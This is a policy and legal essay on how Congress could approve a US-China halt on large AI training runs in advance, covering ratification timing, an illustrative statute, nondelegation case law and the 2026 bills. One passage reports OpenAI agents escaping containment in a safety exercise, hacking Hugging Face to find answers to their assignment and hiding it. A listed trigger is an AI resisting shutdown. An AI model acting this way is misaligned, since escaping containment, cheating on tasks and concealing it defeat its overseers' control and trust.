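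To enter into force, the Paris Agreement needed 55 countries with 55 percent of the world's emissions. When China and the United States joined together, they brought the total to 26 countries and 39 percent, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2016), so the agreement bound neither of them for another two months. Japan's Diet did not approve the agreement until November 8, 2016, 200 days after signature and four days after it had entered into force for others, so Japan had to attend the first meeting of the parties as an observer. A similar delay over a halt could exclude Japan while the United States and China settled the inspection rules for its chip industry.

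A condition on when a treaty takes effect can also protect a country that ratifies early. Japan ratified the Trans-Pacific Partnership on January 20, 2017, three days before Trump withdrew the United States. The agreement could take effect only after ratification by at least six countries with 85 percent of the group's total output, which was impossible without the United States. Japan was therefore not bound by the agreement, and the remaining eleven countries negotiated a new version.

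A condition that is too demanding can keep an agreement from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, including China, the United States, India and North Korea. Any one of them can keep it from taking effect, and after thirty years it still has not. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and allows inspections, required ratification by all twelve signatories. They met this requirement because they all wanted the treaty, but the process was slow. Japan deposited its ratification on August 4, 1960, according to Yuhikaku's *南極条約* (1959), and the treaty took effect on June 23, 1961.

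The text of a halt agreement should probably name only the United States and China. Japan and the Netherlands matter a great deal, but mainly for the chips that factories will make in later years, so a halt could work without them for its first weeks. If the text named them too, a dispute in Japan's Diet could stop both superpowers from halting.

An entry-into-force clause doesn't prevent a race in the months before the agreement takes effect, when companies in both countries would have a strong incentive to finish their largest training runs. The two governments could promise a standstill from the day of signature, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for SALT I. But this would bring back the imbalance in a new form, because only the Chinese government could make private companies stop without a new law. China would probably refuse a standstill unless Congress had already passed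 the ban.

China also has a reason to let the Senate vote first. Senators might insist on changes to the text, and under Chinese law any major change to the country's negotiating draft has to go back to the State Council. China loses little by waiting, since it can approve the final version in days. But American senators might not want to vote for a halt that China had not approved, so each side could end up waiting for the other.

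The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that China can complete its approval of a treaty and then wait for the United States before binding itself. China's Standing Committee approved the convention on December 30, 1996, but China didn't deposit its ratification document until April 25, 1997, 116 days later. The United States deposited its own the same day, one day after the Senate's vote. The timing doesn't prove that they coordinated, because the convention was due to take effect on April 29 regardless and both wanted to be members from the start. The two governments could do the same with a halt and set a date by which both must have finished.

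## A law approving an AI halt in advance, worked through

Congress could approve a finished halt agreement before a crisis by combining parts of laws it has already passed. The statute sketched here is only an illustration, and its numbers are guesses. It assumes that the American and Chinese governments have signed a standby text that is based on the MIRI draft and adds the ratification and activation steps the draft lacks.

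### The illustrative statute

| Part | What the statute would provide |
|---|---|
| Approved text | Congress approves the signed text, attached in full, and lets the President ratify it at once |
| Changes without a new vote | The President may agree with China on any training cap from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and may update the list of covered chips |
| Finding | The President certifies that a listed danger exists, that China is activating the agreement at the same time, and that American inspectors can enter China's declared data centers |
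| Disapproval window | The halt starts five days after Congress receives the finding, unless a joint resolution against it has become law |
| Implementing powers | The chip register and trial inspections start when the statute passes; the ban on training above the cap starts at activation |
| Expiry and renewal | Unused approval expires after four years; an activated halt ends after 180 days unless Congress extends it |

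Because the statute includes the agreement's whole text, Congress would vote on the actual wording. The statute would also state that it is the "further affirmative legislation" that the 1961 arms control law requires. Once the President ratified the agreement, China would have a binding American commitment, though the main duties would not apply until activation.

The range for the cap has to be wide enough to last until the four-year expiry. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, it falls 81-fold in four years. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^22 just to hold capability steady. A range down to 10^22 covers slightly more than four years. Congress would have to vote again on a cap above 10^24 or on any change to the articles. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council amend articles without ratification, so negotiators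 would have to narrow that clause.

Congress would also have to decide which dangers to list. The list might include an AI system that escapes its developer's control and resists shutdown, a model that passes an agreed test of its ability to design biological weapons, and a very large training run that neither government approved.

Once Congress received the finding, companies could not start new runs above the cap, and they would have five days to stop runs already under way. Members could force a quick vote on a resolution of disapproval, but since *Chadha* such a resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The 180-day limit is the stronger check because the halt ends if Congress does nothing. The standby text would need the same limit, because otherwise the American ban could expire while the United States was still obliged to China to halt.

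The statute would also have to provide four years of funding, compensation for owners who had to move their chips, and a defense against antitrust suits for companies that shared information about their training runs.

### One crisis, three procedures

Suppose that on March 1, 2028, an AI incident persuades the leaders of both countries to stop large training runs. The time until the halt starts depends on how the United States approves the agreement. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

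- China finishes its own steps in time and never causes a delay.
- If the two governments don't have a text yet, they need 30 days to write and sign one.
- The Senate takes as long over a treaty as it took over New START, 258 days from signature, and Congress passes the domestic ban on the same day.
- For the fast-track vote, Congress has already passed a fast-track law for a halt, without the waiting periods in the 2015 trade law. The President submits the bill, which includes the ban, on the day of signature. Both houses finish in 34 days, as they did with the bill for the USMCA.
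- For the text approved in advance, Congress passed the illustrative statute in 2027 and both governments have ratified the agreement. Officials need two days to check the facts and write the finding.
- The President ratifies on the day of the last vote, the halt starts that day, and no court blocks it.

| | Senate treaty | Fast-track vote after signature | Text already approved by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
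| Signature | March 31 (day 30) | March 31 (day 30) | 2027 |
| Final American decision | Senate consent, December 14 (day 288) | Last vote, May 4 (day 64) | President's finding, March 3 (day 2) |
| Halt starts | December 14 (day 288) | May 4 (day 64) | March 8 (day 7) |
| Computation one large data center could perform by then | About 2,300 times the limit | About 510 times the limit | About 56 times the limit |

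The last row uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that a data center with 100,000 H100s reaches the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours.

With the approved text, the halt starts 57 days sooner than with the fast-track vote, but 30 of those days come from having written the agreement earlier. If negotiators had a signed text ready in all three cases, the halt would start after 258, 34 and 7 days. Approval in advance would then save 27 days compared with a fast-track vote, and it would also remove the risk that Congress votes no.

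If the Senate moved as quickly as it did on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, it would consent on day 80. The example simplifies more by assuming that Congress passes the ban at the same time. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed the implementing law 18 months after the Senate consented, and the same delay here would push the halt into 2030.

Fast track would take 180 days longer if it kept the waiting periods in the 2015 trade law. With the same 30 days of negotiation and 34 days in Congress, the last vote would come on day 244, only 44 days sooner than under the treaty procedure. In 2028 that vote would fall on October 31, when members would normally be campaigning.

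A frightened Congress might move faster than any of these precedents. Both houses authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In September 2008 the House rejected a $700 billion bank rescue. Stock prices fell sharply, and the House passed a revised bill four days after the first vote. So advance approval would help most in a crisis that alarmed experts and intelligence agencies but not yet most voters.

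### Delegation to the President

A company ordered to stop training would probably argue that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the President. Whittingham's *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Field v. Clark* (1892) that the ban on doing so is "universally recognized".

The Court nevertheless upheld the law. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee and several other goods in free of duty. It directed the President to suspend this exemption for any country whose duties on American products he found unequal and unreasonable, and it fixed the duties that would then apply. The Court held that the President was only establishing the fact that Congress had made its policy depend on. A finding that activates an approved halt would work in much the same way.

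In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Court allowed the President more discretion. Congress had let him change a tariff by up to 50 percent to make up for differences in production costs between the United States and other countries. President Coolidge had used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow.

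This test has been easy to pass. According to a Harvard Law Review comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave him no standard for deciding when to do so. The other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the test by six votes to three. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Telecommunications companies must pay into it at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and Congress set no numerical ceiling on that rate. The majority said that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of the power it gives, and that it must give more guidance when a decision will affect the whole economy.

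The illustrative statute would probably survive a nondelegation challenge because it states a purpose, lists the dangers, sets a range for the cap and limits the halt to 180 days. Even the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* accepted that Congress may leave some decisions to the executive. They objected mainly that the FCC was setting a tax whose rate Congress had not fixed.

A statute that let the President act "whenever national security requires" would be riskier, although a 1794 law was almost as broad. That law, which Justice Kavanaugh cites in his concurrence in the same case, let the President stop ships from leaving port whenever, "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". The President could use this power only while Congress was away, and any embargo ended 15 days after Congress returned.

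The Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) gives Congress a further reason to be explicit. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices held that the act doesn't authorize tariffs.

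Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the Court requires clear authority from Congress, as it did in its 2022 ruling on power plants. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) points out that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three justices refused to make an exception for emergencies, or to exempt these tariffs on the ground that they involve foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

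The case was about what an existing statute means, so Congress can avoid the problem by writing clearly. Roberts observed that when Congress has given Presidents power over tariffs, it has used words like "duty", capped the rates or set time limits, and required steps such as investigations first. One law allows an import surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days. A halt statute should likewise name the ban on training and set its limits. A President who tried to stop training under the vague words of an old emergency law would be in a much weaker legal position.

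The tariff litigation also suggests that a halt could stay in force while the courts considered a challenge to it. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings, so the tariffs continued until the Supreme Court decided, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A judge might be less willing to leave a halt in place during a case, because the government can refund a tariff but can't easily make up for months of lost research.

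Companies could also argue that a halt violated their freedom of speech. McBride and Thierer (2025) warn in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that an agreement limiting what AI systems can do might also limit speech protected by the First Amendment. A cap on computation is fairly safe from this objection because it applies whatever a model is trained to say. The MIRI draft's ban on some kinds of research is more open to it, especially if the ban stops people from publishing.

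### Changing the limits after approval

A halt agreement would need to lower its cap as training methods improved, but a new limit set by an international body might not be enforceable in American courts. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) involved methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases it out but lets members agree on exceptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that the agency had allowed more methyl bromide than the members' latest decisions permitted.

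The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim, holding that these later decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that an American court could enforce. The court added that if they were law, Congress might have unconstitutionally given lawmaking power to an international body.

A halt agreement would face the same problem. If its technical body lowered the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, an American company could argue that it only had to obey the old cap. The statute should therefore make each new limit take effect in US law only when the President adopts it by regulation. The agreement should also make a new limit binding only after both governments have accepted it. Otherwise a President who refused a lower cap would put the country in breach.

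Congress has used a similar arrangement for the ozone treaty. The treaty's member countries can vote to phase out listed chemicals sooner, and the faster schedule binds them without a new ratification. The Clean Air Act then requires the EPA to issue matching rules. In 1992 the members moved up the deadline for developed countries to end most chlorofluorocarbon production, from 2000 to 1996. These votes concern dates and quantities of listed chemicals, so they are more like changing a training cap than adding an article on inspections.

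*Consumers' Research* supports this arrangement in two ways. The Court accepted that the FCC could fund different services as technology changed, because Congress had set lasting criteria for choosing them. It also let a private company calculate the figures behind the FCC's rate, because the FCC made the final decision. The same reasoning would favor letting an international body propose a cap that an American official then adopts, although an international body isn't a private company.

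Congress could let the President lower the cap on the day both governments agree, but require 30 days' notice to Congress before the President raises it. The CLOUD Act offers a model for controlling later changes, since it applies its certification rules to them as well as to the original agreement.

### Objections to approving early

Consent can become outdated. By the time of a crisis, many members who voted for the statute might have left Congress, and the technology would have changed. The four-year expiry limits this problem by forcing a new vote, but opponents could block the renewal, and China would know in advance when the American commitment might end. Congress could also miss the date, as it did with the powers to share oil. A shorter term would keep consent more current but make a lapse more likely.

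Members would also be approving a response to a danger they had not yet seen. O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress can't foresee every choice in designing an AI system and will find it easier to judge a specific system than to write general rules. He is writing about the government's own use of AI, but by the same reasoning, Congress might do better to wait for the crisis and judge the actual danger.

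However, the statute leaves only the exact danger unknown. Members would know in detail what companies must do, who may inspect them and how long the halt lasts. They could also test the list of dangers on past incidents. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they had done. If members disagreed about whether that incident should have triggered a halt, they would learn that their list was too vague.

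The statute would also give the President a lot of power. Roberts quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and added that the first emergency declared under the 1977 act, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in effect. A President might declare an AI emergency for economic or political reasons, or use one against a particular company.

Recent events make the second risk easy to imagine. O'Keefe recounts that in March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew them from public release.

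The illustrative statute partly protects against this. The same cap would apply to every company, and the President could activate it only together with China, which has its own reasons to refuse a false alarm. The 180-day limit would stop an emergency from lasting for decades. But China might agree to a halt for reasons unrelated to danger, such as needing time to build more chips, and six months could ruin a small company.

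Some senators would object that the statute bypasses the two-thirds vote required for treaties. The Senate would still vote on the statute, and the 1961 arms control law lets Congress choose this route. This is a stronger reply to the legal objection than to the political one, which is that 34 senators could defeat a treaty but not the statute. If supporters had 67 votes, they could avoid the dispute by submitting the text as a treaty and passing only the ban as a statute.

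A later Congress could repeal the law, though a President who supported the agreement would veto the repeal. Opponents could block its funding more easily, because if Congress paid for inspectors one year at a time, a majority in either house could refuse the next year's money. Providing four years of funding at the start would reduce this risk, though Congress could still cancel any money not yet spent.

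### A President who refuses to act

The statute would allow the President to activate a halt but would not require it. A President who doubted the danger, or who wanted American companies to stay ahead, could never make the finding. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A President with that view could also stop the process at the beginning by vetoing the statute or not ratifying the agreement.

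Congress can't solve this by writing "shall" instead of "may". The President would still decide whether a listed danger existed, and courts have been reluctant to order diplomacy. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court held that Congress violated the separation of powers by requiring the Secretary of State to negotiate an agreement on protecting sea turtles. Congress has kept passing such requirements, and Presidents have sometimes said they would treat them as optional.

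Congress could make refusal more visible by requiring a public report, within ten days of any listed event, explaining why the President had or had not activated the halt. Negotiators could also copy the oil agreement, under which emergency measures go ahead unless governments vote to stop them. The President would then have to object openly, but would still control the officials who enforce the ban.

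Congress could also make the domestic ban start without a presidential finding, for example when a named official certified that a model had failed a safety test. But the President could probably dismiss that official, and the ban would stop American companies without binding China. Most members of Congress willing to accept a joint halt would probably reject a unilateral ban.

### The proposals of September 2026

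Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and presented it on September 23. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had issued safety rules. People who tried to get around the ban could receive up to 20 years in prison.

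According to the summary, the bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Roll Call reports that the new AI department would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Neither account mentions approving an agreement in advance.

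The bill would still create much of the domestic authority a halt needs. Its pause would apply to American companies whether or not China stopped. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. A statute like the illustrative one would meet that objection because the American ban would start only when China's did.

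Seventeen senators wrote to Trump on the day the sponsors presented the bill, just before Xi's visit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement with China. In the passages it quotes, the senators ask for standards on developing and testing models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of checking that each side complies, but they do not say whether the Senate alone, both houses or neither would approve the agreement.

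Other bills in Congress would do much less, or something different. Common Dreams reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill directing a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. In March 2026 Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safety legislation, but would not stop companies from training models in the ones they already have.

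Even modest AI legislation has had trouble getting votes from both parties. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Democrats gained seats in that election but will still be short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. If senators can't agree on domestic safety rules, they will find it even harder to approve a halt that lets in Chinese inspectors.

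None of these bills would approve an AI agreement before a crisis. Galbraith's proposal for advance consent by the Senate could cover an AI agreement, but she was writing about treaties in general. Among proposals about AI, O'Keefe's comes closest. He would ban the government from using AI in certain sensitive functions, such as criminal investigations, until Congress had approved a specific system by statute. The statute would also list which later modifications would need another vote and which would not. A halt law would need the same kind of list, but his proposal concerns domestic surveillance and policing and involves no other country.

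### The case against an AI agreement

Some critics would oppose a halt agreement however Congress approved it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it expects to cheat while American courts make American companies comply, and because it is behind and so benefits if everyone else slows down. They compare this with German behavior under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behavior during the Cold War.

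The second reason depends heavily on the first. If both countries obeyed a halt, the United States would initially keep its lead. Gan's model suggests that the lead would become less secure as chips accumulated, so even then a halt could do the United States some harm. But a halt that only one side obeyed would be more dangerous.

Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would see no change in any inventory when it switches from one to the other. This is a strong argument against an agreement that permits some uses of AI and bans others. It is weaker against a cap on training, because the largest runs need big buildings, a lot of electricity and tens of thousands of specialized chips. But better training methods will make small hidden clusters more useful, so the argument against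 a cap will become stronger over time.

McBride and Thierer doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means. A halt could largely avoid that dispute by limiting computation. Their objection to monitoring is harder to answer. They expect inspectors to need deep access to models, data and code, and they expect companies and governments to refuse it. The MIRI draft does require companies to open their code and training data to review before large training runs. McBride and Thierer support talks with other countries about AI safety but oppose binding limits, which they expect authoritarian governments to ignore.

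Approving an agreement early could make unequal compliance worse. The American ban would be ready for courts to enforce, while China's compliance would still depend on its leaders. To prevent this, the illustrative statute requires access for American inspectors before activation. But the President alone would certify that access, and a President eager for a halt might accept a few arranged visits as sufficient. Congress could require the intelligence agencies to send their own written assessment with the President's finding, so that members would at least know if the agencies disagreed.
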